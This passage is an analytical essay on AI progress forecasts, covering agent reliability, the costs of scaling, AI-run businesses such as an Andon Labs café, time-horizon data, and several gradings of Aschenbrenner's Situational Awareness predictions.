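In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and programmer, called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote "I’ve never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin points out that the models had simply become less likely to make a mistake at each step, without visible progress on supposed obstacles such as learning continually from experience. If a job has 100 steps, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, while one that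 gets each right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A small improvement can therefore make an agent suddenly worth using. Karpathy's remark was about programming, though, and did not include a new date for AGI.

Toby Ord expects progress to slow from 2027 because reinforcement learning and longer thinking will cost too much to keep delivering large gains. Wiblin had made a similar argument in January 2026, that AI agents were on course to cost more than the people they replaced. He largely withdrew it after Redwood Research found that agents' costs had stayed at about 3% of the cost of human labor as tasks got longer. That finding addresses the cost of using agents, but not Ord's separate point about the cost of scaling reinforcement learning.

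Wiblin thinks the strongest reason for doubt is untidy work, where nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and it bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A San Francisco shop that the company opened under an AI manager lost $30,000 in about three months. New businesses run by people often lose money too, so the losses prove little, but the mistakes show poor planning.

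In a simulation of a vending-machine business, by contrast, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. The simulation's designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000. Wiblin therefore concludes that models are improving at untidy work, but that there is no way to tell whether they are improving faster or slower than at tidy work. If training on tasks with checkable answers also improves judgement elsewhere, the gap between the two could close quickly. If it doesn't, models could become superhuman programmers while still running businesses badly.

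In late 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside the companies. He compared the tasks that agents complete at OpenAI and Google with the forecasts from METR's trend and *AI 2027*, and found that real horizons were far shorter. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than in either forecast. He blames the way researchers build benchmarks, since tests that a computer can mark leave out most of the messiness of real work.

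Naam's comparison is useful because it concerns AI researchers' own work. It may understate progress, because staff tend to give better agents harder work, which lowers the success rate at any given task length. He also had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Both results could be right if models were speeding up research mainly by doing very many short tasks. A long time horizon would then be a poor test of whether AI had begun to automate research.

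### Grading Aschenbrenner's predictions

In June 2025, a year after the essays appeared, Nathan Delisle checked Aschenbrenner's numbers against public data and found most held up. Spending, chip production and electricity use were close to the forecast, and revenue was several months behind it. Grok 3's training compute was about a third of an OOM above the trend, while that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models was a third to a half of an OOM below it. The largest training clusters Delisle could verify had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with about 300,000 on the trend. That gap had closed by June 2026, when Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents.

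Delisle's support for the other two drivers is weaker. He estimated that published improvements in algorithms had made models 3.5 to 10 times more efficient since GPT-4, and he divided by 15 months to get 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. But 27 months had passed between GPT-4's release and the audit. Dividing by 27 gives 0.2 to 0.4 OOMs a year, which is less than Aschenbrenner's half an OOM, though it leaves out any improvements the companies kept secret. For unhobbling, Delisle tested a rate of half an OOM a year, although Aschenbrenner had not given a number.

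Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of the technical and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on course by May 2026. Before the first reasoning models came out, Aschenbrenner expected models to gain a great deal from thinking longer. He also expected AI to master GPQA, a doctoral-level science test, within one or two model generations, and the best score rose from about 60% to 94% in roughly two years. Dubach thought that a careful reader of industry analysis could have made most of these predictions separately, and that Aschenbrenner's contribution was to commit to dates for all of them together.

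Two other gradings rely heavily on AI. Claude did the analysis for the March 2026 scorecard that called revenue the clearest miss. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026), which grades eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions, discloses that Claude substantially assisted with the research and drafting and that more than 30% of the text is probably AI-generated. It marks three predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. It marks one as wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind.

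The two-year scorecard takes its verdict on compute and algorithms from Delisle, so it is not an independent check. It also gives 2040 as the median date in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. This appears to be the AI Impacts survey, for which Sarma and colleagues give 2047. Their review also needs some care, because language models wrote most of its first draft, though human researchers then checked and revised it.

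The scorecard left the forecast of AGI by 2027 open. Its author will mark the forecast wrong if, by 1 January 2028, no system has demonstrably automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering, but he had not yet decided what fraction would be meaningful. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its research, which might already qualify, whereas Aschenbrenner forecast a system that could do the whole job.
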